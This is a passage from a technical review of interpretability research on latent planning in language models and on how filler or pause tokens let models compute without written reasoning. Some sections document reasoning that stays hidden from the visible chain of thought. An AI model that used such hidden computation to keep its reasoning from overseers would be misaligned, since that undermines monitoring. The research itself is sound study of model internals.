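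This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. But the extra tokens also add computation, so the researchers trained a control model in which the extra token both makes the prediction and supplies the lasting information. The separated design beat this control by about 0.02 at all five sizes. The benefit therefore seems to grow with size because of the added computation, while the part that comes from separating the jobs stays constant. The two jobs appear to compete, but only slightly, in line with the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2.

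### Decoding a future word and planning for it

Before these experiments, Pal and colleagues had used probes and related methods on the activation at a single position to decode tokens beyond the next one (*Future Lens*, 2023). They did not call this planning, although some later researchers treated similar results as evidence of planning.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain why being able to decode future tokens isn't enough to show that a model plans. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but continuing that series takes no planning. They set two causal conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

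Forward planning alone could just be memory. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may retrieve "Austin" at "Texas" and store it until the end of the sentence. Removing the representation would then change the final word, but the model would still write "is" before it. An effect on earlier words is stronger evidence because it shows that the model uses the future word to select the words before it. It also rules out that the model only stores a constraint, such as a rhyme sound, and selects a suitable word at the end.

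### Planned rhymes in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues found a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku where one position prepares results for later tokens. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme to suit the new ending.

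The same intervention at other tokens had no effect, so the plan mattered at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method may miss some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

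A J-lens experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives similar evidence with a different method. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "fight" and "light" turned "coming fight" into "morning light", so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

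This is only one example. The swap covered every position, as the spider swap did, so it can't show which positions hold the plan. The vector for "light" might also promote "morning" by association, whether or not the model plans to end the line with "light". Applying the same swap in text where no rhyme is expected would help to distinguish association from planning. The attempt to reproduce the J-lens findings on Qwen 3.6 27B did not replicate the planned rhymes.

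### Choosing an article before its noun

A simpler test uses the choice between "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to produce "an" before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always produced "a", while the largest produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

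Features for "accountant" were active at "is". Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where models had wrongly chosen "a", including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. There was almost no effect for nouns that take "a", presumably because "a" is the default.

The "accountant" features rely on intermediate features to promote the right article. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features, leaving only the direct effect of the "accountant" features on the score of "an", that effect was much weaker. Another possible explanation, that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the number determines the verb. Models below 14 billion parameters could work out such numbers, which a plan would need, but failed to use them for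 the earlier verb and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged activations at the question mark over questions with the same answer and subtracted the average for another answer. Adding the difference at the question mark changed both the noun in the answer and the article before it, and the effect on the article appeared in all 23 models. The study covers far more models but doesn't include the frozen-feature check, so some of the effect on the article could be direct.

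### Rhymes in open models

Maar and colleagues used the same method on couplets, with ten rhyme sounds. They added the difference between two sounds at the last word of the first line. This usually made the second line rhyme with the new sound about as often as unaltered lines rhymed with the old one. This result alone doesn't show that the model plans the rhyme, because it could look up the altered sound when it reaches the end of the second line.

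Maar and colleagues therefore removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to supply that word again. If the earlier words lead up to the rhyme, the model should still choose a word with the right sound more often than chance. Every model did so, about as often for the altered lines as for the unaltered ones. They conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion parameters and up.

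Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of such preparation when Qwen-3 writes couplets. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final rhyme. They then removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under this intervention, and had the model complete each with the intervention still active. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line. If the earlier words had been preparing for that rhyme, the altered line should have led to it more often. The circuits they traced mostly retrieve the rhyme sound near the end of the second line.

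The two findings may both be right if models plan only a few words ahead. The test by Maar and colleagues keeps every word except the last, so a phrase like "bathed in golden" can lead to "light" even if the rest of the line did not influence that choice. In Gemma 2 9B, they also found two attention heads that carry the rhyme information and influence the output mostly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features for specific upcoming words, such as one for "night" shortly before "in the night". Repeating the last-word test with more of the line removed each time would show how far back the preparation goes.

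Ma and Rui (2026) asked in *Where's the Plan?* whether the line break holds the rhyme in open models as it does in Claude. In the largest models of three families, probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word, about eight tokens ahead. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at one position, in all layers, with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the new rhyme.

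| Model | Replaced at the last word of line 1 | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. The other models used the rhyme information at the last word, even though a probe could also find it at the line break in the larger ones. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing one layer at a time showed that the rhyme's influence moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this move to five attention heads. Transferring only what these heads copy from the last word switched the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for replacing the whole vector in the best single layer.

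These figures come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each. They show that models often don't use a readable rhyme, and that size alone doesn't determine where a model stores it. They don't establish backward planning even in Gemma 3 27B, because the test measured only the rhyme. The prompts also supplied the first few words of the second line, so the model couldn't adapt those to the rhyme. Measuring how the remaining words before the rhyme change would test whether the line break holds a plan or only the rhyme's sound.

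### Planning and improvising in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to poetry and code. A feature counts as planning if it promotes a later token, and if suppressing it removes that token from the output and also changes the next token and at least one token in between. Given the line about the carrot, Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features passed the test. Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word. Gemma seems to have improvised the kind of rhyme that Claude planned, although this result comes from a single prompt.

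The researchers also ran the test on 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest. In one task, the program has to sort pairs by their second element, which Python indexes as 1. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" it would need several tokens later. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the "1" never appeared.

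Strongly suppressing a feature can also disrupt a program in ways unrelated to a plan. Nainani and colleagues excluded nonsensical outputs and cases in which the later token was already in the prompt. But a feature passes the first part of the test if the later token is among the tokens it promotes most, and for some features the other promoted tokens were unrelated to the task. Common tokens such as "1" could match by chance, so suppressing unrelated features equally strongly would be a useful control.

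The base model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both the right continuation and a wrong one, and suppressing the features for the wrong one led it to produce the correct formula. Instruction tuning may therefore help the model choose between plans that the base model can already form.

Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that when a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" during training, the text still supplies "an" as the next input, so the mistake doesn't make "accountant" harder to predict. A model that trains on its own outputs, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, has to continue from its mistakes, so planning may help it more.

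## Whether extra token positions add computation

If a model can compute a result at one position for use at another, it might also benefit from positions that serve no other purpose. Putting ten dots after a question gives a model with 61 layers another 610 sites for computation, one per layer at each dot. At each dot, the model can attend to the whole question and has nothing difficult to predict. But the dots don't make the network any deeper, so any computation they add must be work the model can do in parallel.

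### From no gain to gains without special training

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial language models with dots (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). According to a summary by Brauer and colleagues, the dots brought no benefit, which suggested that ordinary models did not use filler tokens.

Models trained with filler did better. In *Think Before You Speak* (2023), Goyal and colleagues pretrained a transformer to use up to 50 pause tokens, a kind of filler, before responding. This improved its results on common-sense questions and school mathematics, according to London and Kanade's *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025). Introducing the tokens only in fine-tuning gave mixed results. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found that small transformers can learn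 to use filler tokens, but only if their training includes worked solutions whose steps can run in parallel.

London and Kanade show why the training matters in an experiment with two-layer transformers, which they trained to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. This is the light-switch problem again. A simple parallel method uses one unit for each possible count, and unit $j$ checks whether the string has at least $j$ ones. With five ones, the first five units are on, and adding their outputs with alternating signs gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the number is odd. Every unit needs input from the whole string, but the causal mask gives only the string's last position access to all of it. Pause tokens after the string add more positions with that access.

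With no pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance once the strings reached 100 bits. Without the causal mask, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and it was higher still with the mask and one pause token per bit. But no network beat chance when trained only on the final answer. The researchers had to add hints during training that specified which count each pause token should check. The network without pause tokens received a different hint, the answer for the string so far, so the hints may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

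Large models no longer need such training to benefit from filler tokens. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported this for recent versions of Gemini and Claude in 2025 and 2026. Brauer and colleagues cite one of these results, in which 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18 to 34 per cent. The higher figure matches the 34 per cent in Redwood Research's test of latent reasoning, so the score on that test seems to depend on filler.

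*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared the accuracy of 13 models with and without filler, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as the filler. The models saw ten worked examples in the same format and then had to answer immediately. The table shows accuracy for five of the models before and after adding filler.

| Model | Five to seven nested operations | Four-digit multiplication |
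|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The largest gain in the full comparison, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested operations, is unreliable. That model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instructions, and the researchers discarded those answers, so the remaining problems were probably easier. The other results show that the benefit is real but far from universal, since the same filler can help a model with one kind of arithmetic and not another.

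### Four tasks on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

To find out what happens at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues studied two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Neither has had reinforcement learning for written reasoning, so their ability to use filler can't come from that. The prompts asked for an immediate answer and included five worked examples with filler in them. There were four tasks:

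- adding a number to a fact, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"
- adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
- naming a letter in a word that the model has to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana
- solving a system of equations with made-up variable names

Solving the equations requires no outside facts. In one prompt, *bec* is 50, *cad* is twice *bec* minus 21, and the model has to find twice *cad* minus 29. To do this, it has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring irrelevant variables. The table gives the accuracy without filler and with the best filler.

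| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a recalled word | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

Counting filler changed 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers on two facts from wrong to right, but the net gain was small, so a good number must have changed from right to wrong. Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

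Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet helped about equally. Scrambling the numbers or letters lowered accuracy by about 10 points on the first task, so having a predictable sequence seems to matter more than which tokens it contains. Accuracy rose with the number of filler tokens, then levelled off, and fell when there were very many. Filler before the question did not help, which is consistent with the model using filler positions to process the question, since those positions can't attend to later tokens.

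### From the question to the dots to the answer

In DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer gives 70 to 90 per cent of its attention to the instructions and worked examples. Adding filler mostly changes how it divides the rest. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8 per cent in layer 40. With filler, that figure falls to 3 or 4 per cent, and the filler gets 13 per cent with ten dots and 18 per cent with a hundred. The dots attend to the question in the middle layers, and later dots attend to earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from question to filler to answer.

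Since the dots could merely be attention sinks, the researchers also applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position and recorded which number ranked highest. When DeepSeek V3 correctly added two facts with ten dots, the two facts and their sum were easiest to read at different sites:

| Value | Best site | Share of examples in which it ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| First fact | The label "Filler:" before the dots, layer 50 | 79% |
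| Second fact | One of the dots, layer 51 | 58% |
| Sum | The answer position, layer 59 | 89% |

A Jacobian lens identified the same three sites, with percentages within two points of these. The first fact was generally readable near the start of the filler, the second further along, and the sum only in the last layers before the answer. Without filler, both facts were only weakly readable and did not occupy separate positions.

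These depths leave few layers for the addition. The model has 61 layers, and a vector at a dot in layer 51 can influence the answer position only from layer 52 onwards. Either the model adds the numbers in its last ten layers, or it uses them earlier in a form that the lens decodes less well.

When the model answered wrongly, the lens still showed both facts but usually not the sum. The sum ranked among the top two numbers in 22 per cent of correct examples and 2 per cent of wrong ones. The model had usually retrieved the facts but failed to combine them. On questions about capitals, however, the city's name was less often readable when the answer was wrong, so the model sometimes failed to retrieve it.

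The same approach can find values that the researchers haven't specified in advance. They subtracted the average lens output over all examples, which removes tokens that always appear, and added up the rest across layers and filler positions. For the equations, the value of the variable in the question (79 in the example above) was among the top two numbers in 82 per cent of correct examples. The top five included it in 95 per cent, the doubled value after it (158) in 86 per cent and the starting value (50) in only 22 per cent. Only the starting value is in the prompt, so the filler positions mostly contain values the model has computed rather than repeated input.

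### Transplanting the cache

To test whether the answer depends on this content, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on two prompts and copied the cached keys and values at the filler positions, in every layer, from one run (the donor) into the other. They left the rest of the second prompt unchanged, including its question. If the answer position relies on the filler, copying them should move its output towards the donor's answer.

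The donor's answer rose in rank on every task tested. For a fact plus a number, with 100 dots, it moved from rank 96 among all possible next tokens to rank 11. For the equations, it moved from rank 236 to rank 15, although the two prompts differed only in a value that the model had to compute.

A more detailed test used sums of two facts and 50 dots. The two prompts shared one fact, so only the other fact could change the answer. The filler region had 53 positions, including the tokens around the dots. For each fact, the researchers selected the positions where the lens read it in more than 15 per cent of examples. They then transplanted either those positions or all the others.

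| Fact that differs | Positions transplanted | Ranks gained by the donor's answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | all 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where the lens reads it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | the other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | all 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where the lens reads it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | the other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

The 12 positions for the first fact recovered 93 per cent of the whole region's effect, and the 16 for the second recovered 85 per cent. The other 41 positions had a much smaller effect, even though there were more of them. This is good evidence that the lens finds the positions that matter, and that a model can keep two intermediate results at different positions among tokens that have no content of their own.

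The last column shows that the effect is limited. Even when the whole region was transplanted, the model gave the donor's answer in at most 7.4 per cent of these cases. The figure was 13 per cent for one fact plus a number and 6.4 per cent for the equations. For the equations, the transplant changed the answer in 35 per cent of cases, but usually to one that was wrong for both prompts. By comparison, replacing the activations at the last word of a line switched the rhyme in at least 75 per cent of couplets. A gain of 70 ranks is also a smaller effect than it sounds, because the donor's answer can pass dozens of unlikely numbers and still be unlikely.

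The figures may be low partly because the original question is still in the context. The answer position can read it directly, as it does without filler, and combine that information with the transplanted content. Blocking the answer position's attention to the question while transplanting the filler would test this explanation.

The researchers also chose tasks whose intermediate results are single numbers or names, and the lens can't show anything that has no counterpart in the vocabulary. Most measurements used models with weights compressed to 4 bits. The 8-bit version of DeepSeek V3 gave nearly the same results for two facts, except that the best position for the second fact was four tokens later.

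### Seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B with 17 kinds of filler, including number sequences, lists of animals or fruits, the word "pause" and random tokens. The kind of filler affected Qwen3-235B's results much more than DeepSeek V3's. With 100 filler tokens and no worked examples, 12 kinds raised accuracy on four-digit multiplication and 5 lowered it. Random numbers and the digits of pi were among those that lowered accuracy, but they raised it when ten worked examples were included.

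The effect of filler also depended on the task. All 17 kinds helped the model count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped it with nested operations, which it almost always got wrong anyway. In a newer model, Qwen3.5-397B, using lists of animals or colours as filler lowered accuracy on multiplication from 91 per cent to almost zero. The model had produced long outputs instead of following the short answer format, so this drop has little to do with its ability to multiply. Filler can apparently change how a model approaches a task as well as how much it computes.

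One experiment is evidence against the idea that filler positions serve as a workspace. Without worked examples, adding counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. The researchers then blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, so those positions couldn't hold any information about the numbers in the question. Accuracy was still 60.7 per cent. In this case the gain can't come from work on the question at the filler positions. It might come from a change in how the answer position distributes its attention, or from the greater distance between question and answer.

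This doesn't contradict the transplants in DeepSeek V3, which showed that the filler's content influences the answer, but not that it causes the higher accuracy. Qwen's 3.6-point gain is also much smaller than the 30-point gain on the equations. Applying the same block to DeepSeek V3 while it solves the equations would show how much of its gain depends on reading the question from the dots.

The evidence that Qwen uses the filler positions is stronger for counting variables. Baherwani and colleagues compared filler made of animal names, which helps a lot, with filler made of Fibonacci numbers, which helps little. At layer 75, probes on the average activation across the filler predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time with animal names and 55 per cent with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They also patched activations from a run with animal names into one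 with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. Patching any layer they tested up to layer 30 recovered more than 90 per cent of the difference in accuracy. The figure had fallen to 40 per cent by layer 60 and was slightly negative from layer 70.

The researchers conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. However, patching the lowest layer is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals in the prompt, so it would have an effect wherever the benefit arose. The weaker effect of patching higher layers is more informative, and suggests that the answer position has received most of the useful information from the filler by about layer 70 of 94. Patching a single position had no effect, so whatever helps is spread over many tokens, unlike the two facts in DeepSeek V3.

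### What padding adds in theory

Theorists call filler tokens "padding" and study what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute when given enough of them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, use padding tokens to test many possibilities at once. For instance, a transformer could check whether any three of 20 numbers add up to 100 by using 20³ = 8,000 padding tokens, one for each way of choosing three places in the list. Each token fetches its three numbers and checks their sum. The next layer attends equally to all the padding tokens to get the share that passed, which is 0 if there is no solution and at least 1/8,000 if there is one.

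The general version evaluates logical formulas. If a formula has $k$ variables and each can stand for any of $n$ positions in the input, $n^k$ blank tokens are enough for all combinations. Each further layer resolves one more part of the formula. To resolve "there is an $i$" or "for every $i$", attention averages over the $n$ tokens that differ only in $i$ and returns $c/n$, where $c$ is the number of values for which the rest of the formula holds. The network then checks

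$$\frac{c}{n} > \frac{1}{2n} \quad \text{(for at least one } i\text{)}, \qquad \frac{c}{n} > 1 - \frac{1}{2n} \quad \text{(for every } i\text{)}.$$

If majority tests are added, such formulas cover every problem in TC0, the class that contains everything a fixed-depth transformer can compute. With padding, a transformer can therefore solve every problem in TC0 but none outside it, so padding does not remove the limit on tracking five shuffled cups, which holds if TC0 ≠ NC1.

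London and Kanade reached a similar result by building circuits out of pause tokens, with one token for each gate and each wire. One transformer layer copies the outputs of earlier gates to the wires, and the next combines them at the following gates, so each circuit layer takes two transformer layers. They proved outright that padding lets transformers with fixed-precision numbers compute functions that they otherwise can't. They also proved that padding can't replace depth in this setting. For any number of layers, a deeper network can compute some function that a network with that many layers can't, even if the padding grows as any fixed power of the input's length.

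No one has yet proved whether padding adds computational power when the numbers are more precise. Both constructions also make particular assumptions about attention and arithmetic, but Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that few of these matter. As long as each vector has enough bits to tell the positions apart, what a padded transformer can compute depends on the number of layers and the precision, but not on the type of attention or the width of the vectors.

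These theorems don't explain the gains in large models very well, because they require far more padding than the experiments used. Merrill and Sabharwal come closer to an explanation with a proof that padding lets a decoder imitate an encoder, despite the decoder's causal mask. The padding consists of one block per layer, each as long as the input. In every layer, each block attends to the block before it, which gives it access to the whole input. A 61-layer model would need 6,100 padding tokens for a 100-token prompt. Even a few dots might provide some of this benefit, because they come after the question and can attend to the variable definitions when the relevant variable is already known.

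The equations are still a surprising case because solving them requires a chain of dependent steps, and filler can't increase the number of steps a model can run in sequence. But the chain has only four operations (double, subtract, double, subtract), so 61 layers may be enough without filler. The difficulty may instead be finding the right definition among several similar ones, which extra positions could help with.

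### Writing results down

Written reasoning doesn't have the same limit, because when the model writes "79", that result becomes input to the lowest layer. A dot is also input to the lowest layer, but it is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back from the higher layers.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to compare how DeepSeek V3 solves the equations with no filler, with 25 dots and with written steps, on 500 examples each. Without filler, the intermediate results appear at the answer position, the first ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots, they appear in the same layer order but are spread over the filler positions. With written steps, each result appears just before the position where the model writes it. The run with dots looks like the model's usual single pass spread over more token positions, which agrees with the theory.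 But the comparison is visual and covers only one task, and the researchers don't claim it proves a difference in algorithm.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens Are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether a model uses the intermediate results it writes. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on synthetic tasks. According to the summary by Brauer and colleagues, the written results had a causal effect on what followed, and specially trained tokens without readable content could also store them. Changing a written "79" would then change every later step that uses it, as with a variable in a program. The tasks were small and purpose-made, so the experiments don't show how often this holds for the looser reasoning that large models write.

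If written steps store intermediate results, a model that writes them should depend less on its internal store. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ablation that almost eliminated correct answers to two-step questions harmed Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance considerably more when it had to answer immediately than when it wrote out its solution. The researchers attribute this difference to the written text holding what the model would otherwise have to carry in J-space.

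The ablation may exaggerate the difference between written and silent reasoning. It spares the vectors for words the model is about to output, so a model about to write "42" can keep "42" in J-space, while a model that has to hold the number silently loses it. Each written step is also easier than the whole problem, so it may need less of J-space anyway. A fairer comparison would remove the vectors for intermediate results under both conditions, including results about to be written.

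Models can also generate their own filler, as Brauer and colleagues instructed Kimi K2.5 to do before answering the equations. Among correctly formatted outputs, accuracy was 29 per cent without filler, 39 per cent with 25 dots and 46 per cent with 25 counting tokens. The model generated these tokens one at a time, as in written reasoning, but their sequence was fixed in advance, so the tokens could not carry intermediate results back to the lowest layer.

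Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, trained models to choose their extra tokens. Before answering, the model writes a short sequence of reserved symbols that have no meaning at first. In the first stage of training, these symbols can attend to a written solution, but the answer can attend only to the question and the symbols, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the symbols. The model then learns to produce the symbols from the question alone, and reinforcement learning refines the choice. The method performed about as well as written reasoning on tests of mathematics, instruction following and multi-step questions, with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

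These symbols could help in two ways. The choice of symbol can carry a result back to the lowest layer, as a written number does. The activations at the symbol's position can also store a result for later tokens to read, as they do at the dots in DeepSeek V3. Replacing the chosen symbols with a fixed sequence of the same length would remove only the first benefit.
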